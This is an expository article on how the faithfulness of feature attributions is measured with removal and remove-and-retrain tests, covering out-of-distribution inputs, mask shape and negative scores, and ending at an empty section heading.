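# Keeping perturbed inputs in-distribution when scoring explanation faithfulness

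## How removal tests work and why unfamiliar inputs distort them

A feature attribution explains one output of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input (a pixel, an image patch, a word) mattered to that output. The scores can be shown as a heatmap on a photograph or as highlighted words in a text. There are dozens of attribution methods, and they often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

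Anyone who acts on an attribution therefore needs to know whether it is faithful, meaning that it matches what the model relied on. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives the examples of a clinician who wants to know whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and of US lenders, who must by law state their principal reasons for refusing credit. People can't judge faithfulness by whether an attribution looks sensible to them. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) notes that a classifier may detect cows by the grass around them. A faithful heatmap would highlight the grass, and an annotator who expected it to highlight the cow would mark it wrong. There is also no ground truth to check an attribution against, since, as *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker,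 Erhan and colleagues, 2018) remarks, anyone who knew what was important to the model would not need to estimate it.

The usual substitute is a removal test. The experimenter removes the features that the attribution ranks highest, runs the model again and measures how much its output changes.

### Masks and fills

An image classifier expects a value at every pixel, so nobody can simply take a pixel away. Something has to go in its place. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, split the operation in two. A mask $M$ records which features go and which stay, with a one for each of the $k$ features at the top of the ranking and a zero for the rest. A fill (they call it imputation) then supplies a value wherever the mask has a one. With zeros as the fill, the perturbed input is

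$$x' = (1 - M) \odot x,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two position by position.

Besides zero, experimenters have filled the removed parts of an image with a constant grey, the image's average colour, a blur or random noise. For text, they delete the words and close the gap, or replace each word with a special MASK token. In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, they can also block attention from the rest of the network to the removed words. The scores depend heavily on which method they choose.

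### Deletion, insertion and the two removal orders

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, gave the removal test its general form for images. Their procedure sorts the regions of an image by attribution and destroys them one after another, highest first, an order they call most relevant first (MoRF). At each step it records $f$, the model's score for the class it predicted on the intact image. If the attribution has found what the model used, $f$ should fall steeply. The summary figure is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

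$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \sum_{k=0}^{L} \left[ f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right],$$

averaged over all images, where $x^{(0)}$ is the intact image and $x^{(k)}$ the image after $k$ removals. In their experiments each region measured 9 by 9 pixels, and they stopped after 100 regions, or 15.7% of the image. The fill was random noise, and they chose it for a reason. They wanted a region to count as highly relevant if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowers the score, and did not want to restrict the test to one specialised way of removing information.

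Petsiuk and colleagues' deletion test plots the class probability against the fraction of pixels removed and takes the area under the curve (AUC). A low area is good. Since $f(x^{(0)})$ is the same at every step, AOPC is the starting score minus the average height of the curve, so the two summaries agree whenever they cover the same stretch of it. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) interprets a deletion AUC of 0.27 for a picture of an albatross as meaning that about 27% of the pixels must be removed before the model no longer recognises the bird at all. That interpretation holds only if the curve stays near 1 and then drops sharply, because a gradual decline can enclose the same area.

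The insertion test instead starts from a blank or blurred image and restores pixels from most to least important. A larger area under the curve gives a better score. If insertion and removal use the same fill, restoring the top 10% of pixels produces the same image as removing the bottom 90%. An insertion curve is therefore a least-relevant-first (LeRF) removal curve read from right to left. In LeRF removal, a good attribution should preserve the model's output for as long as possible.

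The tests most common for text are single points on these two curves. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of language models, take the set $R$ of top-ranked words and compute

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus R), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(R).$$

Here $x \setminus R$ is the text without the words in $R$, which the explanation marks as important, and the second formula gives the model only the words in $R$. High comprehensiveness is good because it means that removing these words weakened the prediction, and low sufficiency is good because it means that the words alone were enough to support it. Both scores depend on how many words $R$ holds, so DeYoung and colleagues average each score over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

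Both orders are meant to measure the same property, yet they often rank methods differently, as Rong and colleagues stress. The *ERASER* results include a small example. On a data set of sentence pairs, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from the other, the model's attention weights beat chance on comprehensiveness, scoring 0.105 against 0.081 for random scores. On sufficiency, where lower is better, they did worse than chance, scoring 0.583 against 0.487. Some of this disagreement is legitimate. If a film review contains both "superb" and "a triumph", and either is enough to produce the verdict, an attribution that names only "superb" rightly scores well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues show that the two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order, and conclude that the choice between them is not neutral. But some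 of the disagreement comes from the perturbed inputs themselves.

### Why the size of a drop says little

In an invented example, a classifier gives a photograph a confidence of 0.90 for "heron". When the experimenter paints grey over the top-ranked fifth of the pixels, the confidence falls to 0.30, a drop of 0.60. When the experimenter instead paints grey over a random fifth of the pixels in the original photograph, the confidence falls to 0.35, a drop of 0.55. The attribution's ranking adds only 0.05 to the drop, a twelfth of the 0.60, so the first test on its own makes the support for the attribution look much stronger than it is.

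Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a gentler fill leaves 0.55 after removing the top-ranked pixels and 0.85 after removing random ones. The raw drop shrinks to 0.35, but the margin over random removal grows from 0.05 to 0.30. So a fill that produces larger drops may be worse at distinguishing a good ranking from a worthless one.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, found this pattern in real data. They ran deletion tests on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant, using a test set of 116 scans. They compared six class-specific attribution methods with random removal, and removed patches in four ways. Two methods, "black" and "white", filled the patch with a constant outside the range of intensities in the test scans. The third filled it with the lowest intensity in the same scan, and the fourth, attention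 masking, dropped the patch from the transformer's computation.

| Removal method | Random order | Best attribution | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.009 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.077 |
| Lowest intensity in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.153 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.176 |

*Area under the deletion curve (lower is better), from Poolpol and colleagues; the margins are subtractions.*

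The middle column hardly changes. Nearly all of the change is in the random order, because black patches sharply reduce this model's confidence wherever they are placed. The scores of 0.346 and 0.336 alone would make the two experiments look equivalent, though the first can barely separate any method from chance and the second separates them well. Poolpol and colleagues write that methods perform similarly to random under fixed-intensity fills in general. Their figures support that for black, only in part for white, and not for the lowest intensity in the scan. The study covers one task and one model of moderate accuracy (0.57), so the exact margins probably won't hold for other tasks or models.

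A removal test thus needs at least a random baseline, which Samek and colleagues already had in 2015. But random removal also destroys information, so the 0.55 in the heron example does not measure the damage from the grey paint alone. An attribution also tends to pick out a compact patch, while random choice scatters isolated pixels over the whole image, and a model may react differently to the two. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) concludes from tests on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, that lost information and the strangeness of isolated pixels both contribute to the fall. For a fairer comparison, it masks a random selection of the pixels that an attribution ranks highest, so that both removals fall in the same area.

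### Lost information or a shift in distribution

The best-known statement of the problem comes from Hooker and colleagues. Machine learning ordinarily assumes that a model is used on data from the same distribution as its training data, and an image with some of its pixels painted over violates that assumption. If the model's performance falls, the removed pixels may have been informative, or the input may now come from a different distribution, and the test doesn't show which. They add that a fill is uninformative only if the model has learned in training to treat it that way. For example, a network that has seen grey only on elephants and tarmac may treat a grey fill as evidence of one or the other. To show how large the effect can be, they removed 90% of the pixels at random from ImageNet pictures. The ordinary model's accuracy on these pictures was 0.5%, while a model trained from scratch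 on such pictures reached 63.5%.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, agree that out-of-distribution inputs are a problem but reject this argument for it. They say the cause of the drop is unambiguous for a single trained model. The experimenter replaced certain features and the model's output changed, so the replacement caused the change. The output might have been different had the perturbed input been in-distribution, but that would have required different training data, and therefore a different model.

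A removal test on a fixed network is a controlled experiment, and its result is a fact about that network. Any problem with the score must therefore lie in how people interpret it, which is where Hase and colleagues locate it. When people hear that a word was important to a prediction, they expect to learn how the model came to treat that word as evidence. They expect the answer to depend on the training data and what the model learned from them, not on the random seed (the arbitrary numbers from which training starts) or the model prior (the biases built into the network and its settings before it sees any data). Training has had a chance to override the seed and prior on familiar inputs, but the output on inputs unlike anything in the training data depends largely on them, because the model had nothing to learn from. A score computed from such outputs therefore largely reflects the seed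 and prior, while people expect it to reflect what the model learned. Hase and colleagues call this mismatch social misalignment, a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg.

Their example is as bare as possible. Train a language model to judge the sentiment of single words from a sentiment dictionary, then explain its verdicts by replacing the word with the MASK token. Every input is one word long, so every perturbed input is the same: a lone MASK. The comprehensiveness of any word comes to

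$$f(\text{word}) - f(\text{MASK}),$$

and the second term never varies from one word to the next, except with the class in question. The token never occurred in training, so no data ever shaped that term. Put invented numbers to it. The model is 0.97 confident that "dreadful" is negative. Trained from one seed it happens to give a lone MASK 0.50 for negative, and the word scores 0.47. Trained from another seed it happens to give 0.95, and the word scores 0.02. Both models learned the same thing about "dreadful" from the same dictionary.

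The example is constructed, and the effect is bound to be weaker in longer texts, where most words stay in place. Hase and colleagues do have evidence that it matters there too, since comprehensiveness scores fell by up to 24 points when they trained models to cope with randomly masked text. Their argument also depends on what people expect from such explanations. They define "people" as those who have heard the standard description of these explanations, and grant that populations will differ. An engineer who wants to know what a camera system does when mud covers part of the lens expects the raw response to an unfamiliar input, so the plain removal test is right for her, provided the fill resembles mud. For the ordinary use of attributions, finding out what a model learned to rely on, the argument seems sound and is more exact than Hooker's. It also changes the task from splitting a drop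 into two causes, as in Hooker's version, to making sure that training has shaped the model's output on the inputs the test uses.

### Two meanings of in-distribution

That last condition is easy to confuse with another, because writers on this subject use "in-distribution" both for perturbed inputs that look like natural data and for perturbed inputs the model has been trained to handle.

Sarpong and Commey give a formula that belongs to the natural-looking sense. If $S$ is the set of features that stay, one can define the output without the others as

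$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[ f(X) \mid X_S = x_S \right],$$

the average output over all the complete inputs $X$, as they occur in the data, that agree with $x$ on the features in $S$. No grey paint enters into it, since every input in the average is a possible real one. The difficulty is that somebody has to estimate what the missing part would have looked like given the rest, and for images or text that takes a generative model.

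*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes the other sense of "in-distribution" one of two conditions for a faithful attribution. "Agreement" requires the scores to predict the effect of intervening on the input. "Validity", in the case of masking, requires that the model saw masked contexts during training. A sentence with half its words blanked out can meet this condition even though nobody would write it.

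An input is in-distribution, in the strict sense, when it is like the inputs the model was trained on, so that training has shaped the model's output there. This is different from looking natural to a person, and an input can have either property without the other. A model trained on half-grey photographs handles them competently, however odd they look. Conversely, Samek and colleagues tested a scene classifier on natural photographs of the categories it had learned, but taken from a different collection. Heatmaps based on the model's gradients did worse there than a random ordering, which Samek and colleagues attributed to the model's lack of proper training in that region of image space. The argument of Hase and colleagues requires that training has shaped the output, which a natural appearance does not guarantee.

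### Four questions for every remedy

Researchers have tried to bring perturbed inputs into distribution by changing the model or the values that replace removed features. Either change can introduce a new fault, and asking the same four questions helps to find it.

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) criticizes removal tests for evaluating an explanation with different inputs, or a different model, from those used to produce it. A network retrained to handle grey patches may rely on different features from the original network, so the score may not describe the model whose attribution is being tested.

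The fill that replaces removed pixels can add evidence of its own. Petsiuk and colleagues observe that an oval piece of photograph on a plain canvas can lead a classifier to report a balloon. Blurring avoids the sharp edges but removes too little, because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred region from its surroundings. The paper therefore uses a constant fill for the deletion curve and a blurred canvas for the insertion curve. Filling the region with a generative model makes the problem harder, since the new content may restore the removed evidence or add evidence for another class.

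The shape of a mask can reveal what it hides. A bird-shaped mask suggests that the image contained a bird, whatever values fill the masked region. A model that has learned to use this shape information can keep its accuracy after the informative pixels are gone, in which case a good attribution gets a bad score.

Even the plain removal test can be slow. In 2015, Samek and colleagues needed about 36 hours on a 20-core workstation to run it for two configurations of 5,040 images each. A remedy for unfamiliar inputs can add training runs, require a second model whose own errors someone has to check, or slightly reduce the accuracy of the model under study.

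## Retraining a model on data with the important features removed

A model's output on half-grey images may mean little because the model never trained on such images. Hooker and colleagues address this with a test called remove and retrain (ROAR). It removes the features that an attribution ranks highest from both the training and test images, then trains a new model on what remains. The perturbed inputs are in-distribution for this new model. If its accuracy stays high, the removed pixels held little useful information that the remaining pixels lack.

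### The procedure

The experimenter trains a classifier, then uses it to compute an attribution for every training and test image. In each image she ranks the pixels by attribution and replaces the top fraction with the mean of each colour channel, leaving the labels unchanged. She then trains a network of the same architecture, starting from random weights, on the altered training set and measures its accuracy on the altered test set. Hooker and colleagues replaced 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels. Because training runs produce slightly different networks, they trained five at each level and averaged the results.

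The better the attribution, the faster accuracy should fall as the fraction of pixels removed grows. A deletion curve can describe a single image, but ROAR measures accuracy over a whole data set, so it can compare attribution methods but can't check an individual explanation. As controls, Hooker and colleagues also ranked the pixels at random and with a Sobel filter, which picks out edges. Neither ranking uses the model, so an attribution method worth computing should beat both.

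### A test with a known answer

Hooker and colleagues first tried ROAR on artificial data where they knew which features were informative. Each example has 16 features, generated by

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}, \qquad y = (z > 0).$$

The label $y$ depends only on $z$. The vectors $a$ and $d$ are fixed, while $z$, $\eta$ and $\epsilon$ are random. Only the first four entries of $a$ are nonzero, so only four of the sixteen features depend on $z$, but all sixteen contain the shared noise $\eta$.

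"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" tested ROAR (remove and retrain) on a linear model fitted by least squares, removing features in the worst possible order, with the twelve uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were a good one. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until all the uninformative features, 75% of the total, were gone, which showed that the ranking was bad.

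The formula also explains the fast drop without retraining. The shared noise is roughly ten times as large as the signal, so a least-squares model gives weight to the twelve uninformative features, using them to estimate the noise and subtract it from the other four. Replacing the twelve with their means brings the noise back. The retrained model managed without them because it could learn to cancel the noise within the four informative features. This is awkward for ROAR because the ranking was supposed to explain the original model, which did depend on the twelve features even though they are unimportant in the data.

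### Most common methods did worse than chance

The main experiments used ResNet-50, a standard image-classification network, on ImageNet and two smaller collections, Food 101 (dishes) and Birdsnap (bird species). The network's accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures was 76.68%. With only a scattered tenth of the pixels left, it kept most of that accuracy, reaching 63.53% after training on such pictures, compared with 0.5% without that training.

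Hooker and colleagues then tested three common attribution methods. The plain gradient measures how much the class score would change if a pixel changed slightly. Integrated gradients averages these gradients along a path from a black image to the real one, then multiplies each pixel's average by the difference in its value between the two images. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network. They also tested three methods that compute attributions for 15 noisy copies of the image and combine them. SmoothGrad averages the attributions, SmoothGrad-Squared averages their squares, and VarGrad takes their variance.

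| Ranking | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 76.68 | 84.54 | 66.65 |
| Random | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Sobel filter | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 75.69 | 59.76 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, on gradients | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad, on gradients | 10.41 | 15.69 | 9.23 |

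*Test accuracy in per cent after retraining with the top-ranked 90% of pixels removed (lower is better), from Hooker and colleagues.*

All three common methods did worse than random choice and the edge filter. Hooker and colleagues write that this held at every level of removal, but their figures show that with 10% of pixels removed, guided backpropagation did slightly better than random on all three collections (on ImageNet, accuracy after retraining was 72.29%, against 72.65% for random, and lower is better). Ordinary SmoothGrad did no better than random, despite needing 15 times the computation. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which differ from it only in how they combine the noisy copies, did much better than everything else.

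The failures are oddly large, because a ranking unrelated to the image's content should only tie with random choice. On Birdsnap, integrated gradients left accuracy 22 points higher than random choice did, so it must have systematically left informative pixels in place. Hooker and colleagues made two observations that later proved relevant to this puzzle. Squaring an attribution, which makes the ranking depend on the size of each score and not its sign, was enough by itself to make the common methods slightly better than random. The two winning methods also seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered over the image.

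### What the experiments cost

Applying 18 rankings at five removal levels to three image collections produces 270 altered data sets. Training five networks on each gives 1,350 networks, 450 of them on ImageNet. Hooker and colleagues also ran a version that keeps the top-ranked pixels and removes the rest, which doubles both figures.

The attributions also take a lot of computation, because ROAR needs them for the training images as well as the test images. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 test images. Integrated gradients took 25 gradient computations per image. Running it on 15 noisy copies of each image takes 375, or about 500 million for both sets. A plain removal test requires no training and uses attributions only for the images being tested.

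Sarpong and Commey still count ROAR among the more defensible tests of faithfulness, but say that the computation it requires has confined it to small experiments. Recent uses have also been small. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) runs it on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) applies it to two tables, one of census records and one of credit-card customers, where retraining takes little compute. The paper averages the attributions over all the rows to get one ranking of the columns, then replaces the same columns in every row with their training means. This tests the overall ranking, but can't show whether the explanation given to one customer is right.

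### The scored model is not the explained model

Hooker and colleagues concede that the network they score is not the one that produced the attributions, but they defend the test by considering each possible outcome. If accuracy falls, they argue, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model. If accuracy doesn't fall, the inputs may have been useless to the model, in which case the attribution deserves its poor score. Alternatively, other features may carry the same information, in which case they expect accuracy to drop sharply once the last copy is removed.

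The weakest step in the argument is the inference from the retrained network to the original one. A fall in accuracy shows that the removed pixels held information that a network of this type could not recover from the rest, but it doesn't show that the original network used that information.

The test can be more misleading when accuracy stays high. A classifier might detect pneumonia from a hospital's stamp in the corner of an X-ray, although the lungs would have served equally well. A faithful attribution ranks the stamp first. When the stamp is removed and the model is retrained, the new network learns to use the lungs, so accuracy hardly changes. An unfaithful attribution that ranks the lungs first gets the same result, because the new network uses the stamp. ROAR can't distinguish the two attributions until the removal has reached both regions, even though catching a model that relies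 on a stamp is one of the main reasons for computing attributions.

Hooker and colleagues accept that redundant features make the test invalid for some models. A decision stump, for example, uses only one feature. If a second feature duplicates it, a random ranking can score better than a perfect one. To fix this, they propose recomputing the attributions after each retraining. They did not do this in their experiments, partly because of the scale, and they judged it unnecessary for deep networks.

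### Recomputing the attributions at every step

*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2022) applies this recomputation to text models in a method called Recursive ROAR. It masks the most important tenth of the tokens (words or pieces of words), retrains the model, and uses the retrained model to compute new attributions for the masked texts. The new attributions determine which tokens to mask next, and the cycle repeats until every token is masked. An attribution method passes if masking the tokens it ranks as most important lowers accuracy more than masking the same number of random tokens.

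Suppose a classifier sorts letters to a shop and recognises complaints by the word "refund", although most complaints also contain "money back". The original model barely uses the second phrase, so a faithful attribution ranks it low. Ordinary ROAR therefore removes "refund" early and "money back" much later. In between, the retrained models can still use "money back", so accuracy remains high and the attribution gets no credit for identifying "refund". Recursive ROAR computes new attributions for the model retrained without "refund". That model depends on "money back", so the new attributions should rank the phrase at the top. Recursive ROAR then removes it in the next round, and accuracy falls.

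Recursive ROAR addresses redundancy directly, but it takes longer. Ordinary ROAR computes its attributions once and can train the models for all removal levels in parallel. In the recursive version, each round must wait for the previous round's model and then compute new attributions for the whole training set. With steps of 10%, that means ten sequential rounds for every repetition of every attribution method.

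The other drawback is that, from the second round on, the attributions explain retrained models instead of the original one. In the example, Recursive ROAR gives credit for finding "money back", which the first classifier hardly used. The score describes how well an attribution method works for a type of model on a data set, so it is less useful to someone who has to defend the decisions of one particular model. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) later kept the recomputation but avoided the retraining by using a single model fine-tuned on masked text.

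### Blurring an attribution improves its score

Redundancy concerns which pixels a ranking removes first, but the arrangement of the removed pixels also affects the result, even when the ranking is unrelated to the model. This is the main point of a criticism that first appeared in 2023 and that Song, Cha and Seo revised in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2026).

They start from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. It implies that nobody can learn more about a source by processing a message from it without consulting the source again. Let $Z$ stand for the model and the attribution method, $A$ for the attribution of an image $X$, and $\tilde{A}$ for an altered version of $A$, made without looking at the image, its label or the model. Then

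$$I(Z; \tilde{A} \mid X) \le I(Z; A \mid X),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The altered attribution can't reveal more about the model than the original did. If such alterations nonetheless improve the ROAR score, a better score doesn't prove that an attribution reveals more about the model.

Song and colleagues prove that this can happen with a two-feature example. Each feature is an independent coin flip, and the label equals the first. An accurate attribution ranks highest the feature a model relies on, which is the first or the second with equal probability. Removing the top-ranked feature therefore removes all information about the label only half of the time, and the best retrained model reaches 75% accuracy. A constant attribution that always ranks the first feature higher contains no information about any model, but removing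 that feature every time lowers accuracy to 50%, so the constant attribution scores better.

A trained model would seldom rely on a feature unrelated to the label, so the example proves only that the failure is possible. To see whether it occurs in practice, Song and colleagues altered real attributions in two simple ways, either blurring the heatmap or replacing each value with the highest value in its neighbourhood. They did this for nine rankings on three image collections, removing 10%, 30% and 50% of the pixels, which gives 81 comparisons for each alteration. Blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 comparisons and taking the neighbourhood maximum improved it in 74, though some of these improvements were very small. The scores for Grad-CAM, whose heatmaps are already coarse, did not improve consistently.

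These counts are weaker evidence against ROAR than they appear. Gradient heatmaps are noisy, and averaging neighbouring values is a standard way to reduce the noise. A blurred heatmap can therefore contain less information and still rank the regions more accurately. Some of the improvements may be deserved, but the inequality doesn't show how many.

Comparing two random rankings avoids this difficulty. Song and colleagues removed either scattered random pixels or one random rectangle of the same total area from bird photographs, then retrained the model.

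| Share of pixels removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.56 | 65.86 |
| 50% | 70.99 | 28.15 |
| 90% | 61.95 | 5.33 |

*Test accuracy in per cent after retraining on the CUB-200 bird photographs (lower is better), from Song and colleagues.*

The scattered-pixel and random-rectangle rankings both ignore the model and the image, yet at 90% removal their results differ by almost 57 points. This is because a network can guess scattered missing pixels from their neighbours but can't recover a whole missing object, such as a bird. A random rectangle would therefore look like an outstanding attribution method if it were judged against scattered pixels, the baseline in Hooker's experiments.

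That casts doubt on the best results in Hooker's table. VarGrad reduced accuracy on Birdsnap to 9.23%, slightly above the accuracy after removing a random rectangle from images in a different bird dataset. The training also differed, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. But VarGrad removes compact regions, and some of its lead over removing scattered pixels must come from that. A random baseline with the same compactness would show how much.

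Song and colleagues found that the smoothness of the masks accounts for between 82% and 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy across attribution methods, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed. They measured smoothness by total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring positions. This is a correlation among a small number of methods, and a good method might produce smooth masks because objects are compact. They recommend reporting total variation beside the ROAR score and never ranking methods by ROAR alone, but they don't ask researchers to abandon it. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* claims that its method identifies the decisive features most accurately, because accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about 30% with half the pixels removed, lower than for any competing method. Song and colleagues' evidence suggests that smoother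 masks could produce the same result.

### Negative scores leave evidence behind

Compact masks help explain why a few methods did so well, but not why the common ones did worse than chance. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) traces those failures to the treatment of negative scores.

Many attribution methods give a feature a negative score when it counts against the class. In a handwritten 7, for instance, the long stroke also suggests a 1, so it may get a negative score for "7". ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so the most negative ones stay longest. Cai and colleagues show examples in which the pixels remaining from a 7 form a recognisable 1.

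The features that remain after removal can help the retrained network. In an invented example, a stroke occurs in 100 sevens and 200 ones, so it initially favors "1" by odds of two to one. ROAR removes the stroke from the ones, where its attribution score is positive, but leaves it in the sevens, where its score is negative. The stroke then occurs only in sevens, so a network trained on the altered data can use it to identify a 7 with certainty. The attributions were correct, but removing features according to them made the data set easier to classify. This example assumes that ROAR deletes the stroke from all 200 ones, so the effect will be less complete in real data.

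A feature that supports the right class can still get a negative attribution score. Classifiers usually turn their raw class scores into probabilities that sum to one, so a feature that adds a little to the raw score for "7" and a lot to the raw score for "1" lowers the probability of "7". If the attribution explains that probability, even an accurate method gives the feature a negative score.

Cai and colleagues propose two ways around the problem. One ranks features by the absolute value of their scores, so that strong evidence is removed first whichever class it favours. This fits Hooker's observation that squaring improved every common method. The other, keep and retrain, reverses the removal order. It keeps the highest-ranked features, removes the rest, and counts high accuracy after retraining as success. They compared keep and retrain with ROAR on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10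 and STL10 (somewhat larger photographs), using a different type of network for each.

| Data and test | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ROAR | 78.62 | 88.93 | 89.30 | 97.02 |
| MNIST, keep and retrain | 78.62 | 94.38 | 97.34 | 98.99 |
| CIFAR-10, ROAR | 63.34 | 74.05 | 84.16 | 79.54 |
| CIFAR-10, keep and retrain | 63.34 | 72.58 | 83.45 | 83.86 |
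| STL10, ROAR | 60.19 | 62.16 | 65.85 | 60.66 |
| STL10, keep and retrain | 60.19 | 60.42 | 62.71 | 71.99 |

*Test accuracy in per cent with 90% of the features removed, from Cai and colleagues. Lower is better for ROAR, higher for keep and retrain.*

In every row, the network had a tenth of the pixels, the lowest-scoring tenth under ROAR and the highest-scoring tenth under keep and retrain. Both were usually more informative than a random tenth, which is why the same methods fail ROAR and pass keep and retrain. For the plain gradient and SmoothGrad on CIFAR-10, the highest- and lowest-scoring tenths were almost equally informative. This is unsurprising, because the sign of a gradient shows only whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the class score, not whether the pixel's current value is evidence for the class. Integrated gradients does estimate how much the current value contributes,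 and its highest-scoring pixels were more informative than its lowest-scoring ones on all three data sets.

Hooker and colleagues had found the same reversal but gave it little attention. When only the top-ranked 10% of pixels were kept, their Birdsnap networks reached 62.64% accuracy for integrated gradients and 57.51% for the gradient, against 37.24% for random pixels. They set keep and retrain aside because most methods scored within a narrow range, which made it poor at distinguishing them. Cai and colleagues reply that the comparison was unfair because it mixed methods with signed scores and methods such as VarGrad, whose scores are never negative, and that negative scores had artificially spread out the ROAR results.

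In keep and retrain, the shape of the kept region can reveal the class, which inflates an attribution's score, whereas under ROAR a revealing mask lowers the score. A network that reaches 98.99% accuracy on a tenth of each digit's pixels, almost matching the original model's 99.04%, may be classifying digits by the outline of the mask.

### Fine-tuning in place of retraining

Cai and colleagues also tried adapting the explained model instead of training a new one, to reduce computation. The version that needs the least computation freezes every layer except the last, which turns the network's internal features into class scores, and trains that layer on a tenth of the data for a tenth of the epochs (passes through the data). They estimate that this takes 100 times less computation than keep and retrain. Because most of the original network is unchanged, the result should also better reflect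 the model that the attribution explains.

The network adapts much less with this light fine-tuning than with full retraining. With a random 90% of pixels removed from ImageNet pictures, the lightly fine-tuned ResNet-50 reached 12.98% accuracy, while Hooker's fully retrained networks reached 63.53%. The frozen layers still receive inputs unlike anything they trained on, so the unfamiliarity that ROAR was meant to eliminate largely returns.

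The test still distinguishes between methods on this network. When only the top-ranked tenth of pixels was kept, accuracy was 24.74% with integrated gradients and 35.61% with a version averaged over noisy copies of the input. Removing pixels by absolute value, with the same light fine-tuning, gave less consistent results. On MNIST, removing 90% of pixels reduced accuracy to 11.35% with integrated gradients and 32.87% with random choice. On CIFAR-10, none of the three methods beat random choice at that level.

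Cai and colleagues judge the tests mainly by whether the results agree with theory. They expect integrated gradients to beat SmoothGrad, and SmoothGrad to beat the plain gradient. The keep-and-retrain test produced that order on all three small data sets. Part of the agreement may come from the set-up, since removed pixels were filled with the same baseline that integrated gradients uses to measure each contribution. The expectation failed on a larger network, the Swin transformer, where integrated gradients was barely distinguishable from random choice (9.92% against 8.01% with a tenth of the pixels kept). Cai and colleagues attribute this failure to integrated gradients itself, pointing out that for a function such as $(x_1 - x_2)^2$, explained at (1, 1) from a baseline of (0, 0), it assigns zero to both inputs although both matter. The diagnosis is plausible, but it leaves the tests without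 an independent check, because Cai and colleagues count agreement with theory as support for the tests and blame disagreement on the attribution method.

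## How the shape of the mask can give away the answer

Retraining on perturbed inputs brings them into the network's training distribution, but the network can also learn which mask shapes go with which class. In 2022, Rong and colleagues named this "class information leakage" and worked out how it distorts removal test results.

### Measuring the leak in bits

Their analysis uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. One bit is what a person learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. If a data set has two equally common classes, someone who hasn't seen an image is missing 1 bit of information about its class $C$. The mutual information $I(x';C)$ is 1 if the filled image $x'$ determines the class, and 0 if it leaves both classes equally likely.

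ROAR, the retraining test, measures accuracy and not information, but the two are closely tied. With two equally common classes, half a bit allows the best possible classifier an accuracy of at least 75% and at most about 89%. Rong and colleagues therefore let $I(x';C)$ stand for the outcome of the test, and split it using the mask $M$:

$$\underbrace{I(x';C)}_{\text{outcome}} = \underbrace{I(x';C \mid M)}_{\text{feature information}} + \underbrace{I(M;C)}_{\text{mask information}} - \underbrace{I(M;C \mid x')}_{\text{mitigator}}$$

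The vertical bar means "given". Feature information is what the filled image adds about the class once the mask is known. Mask information is what the mask alone gives about the class, as a black-and-white stencil with no photograph in it. The mitigator is what the mask still adds about the class once the filled image is known.

The total information that the image and mask together contain about the class equals the information in the mask plus whatever the image adds. It also equals the information in the image plus whatever the mask adds. Setting these two sums equal and moving one term to the other side gives the identity, so it holds for any attribution, fill and data set.

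The fill affects the outcome through the mitigator. If the removed pixels all get a value that occurs nowhere else in the image, anyone can recover the mask by looking for that value. The mask then adds no information beyond the image, so the mitigator is zero and all of the mask information contributes to the outcome.

### The left-or-right example

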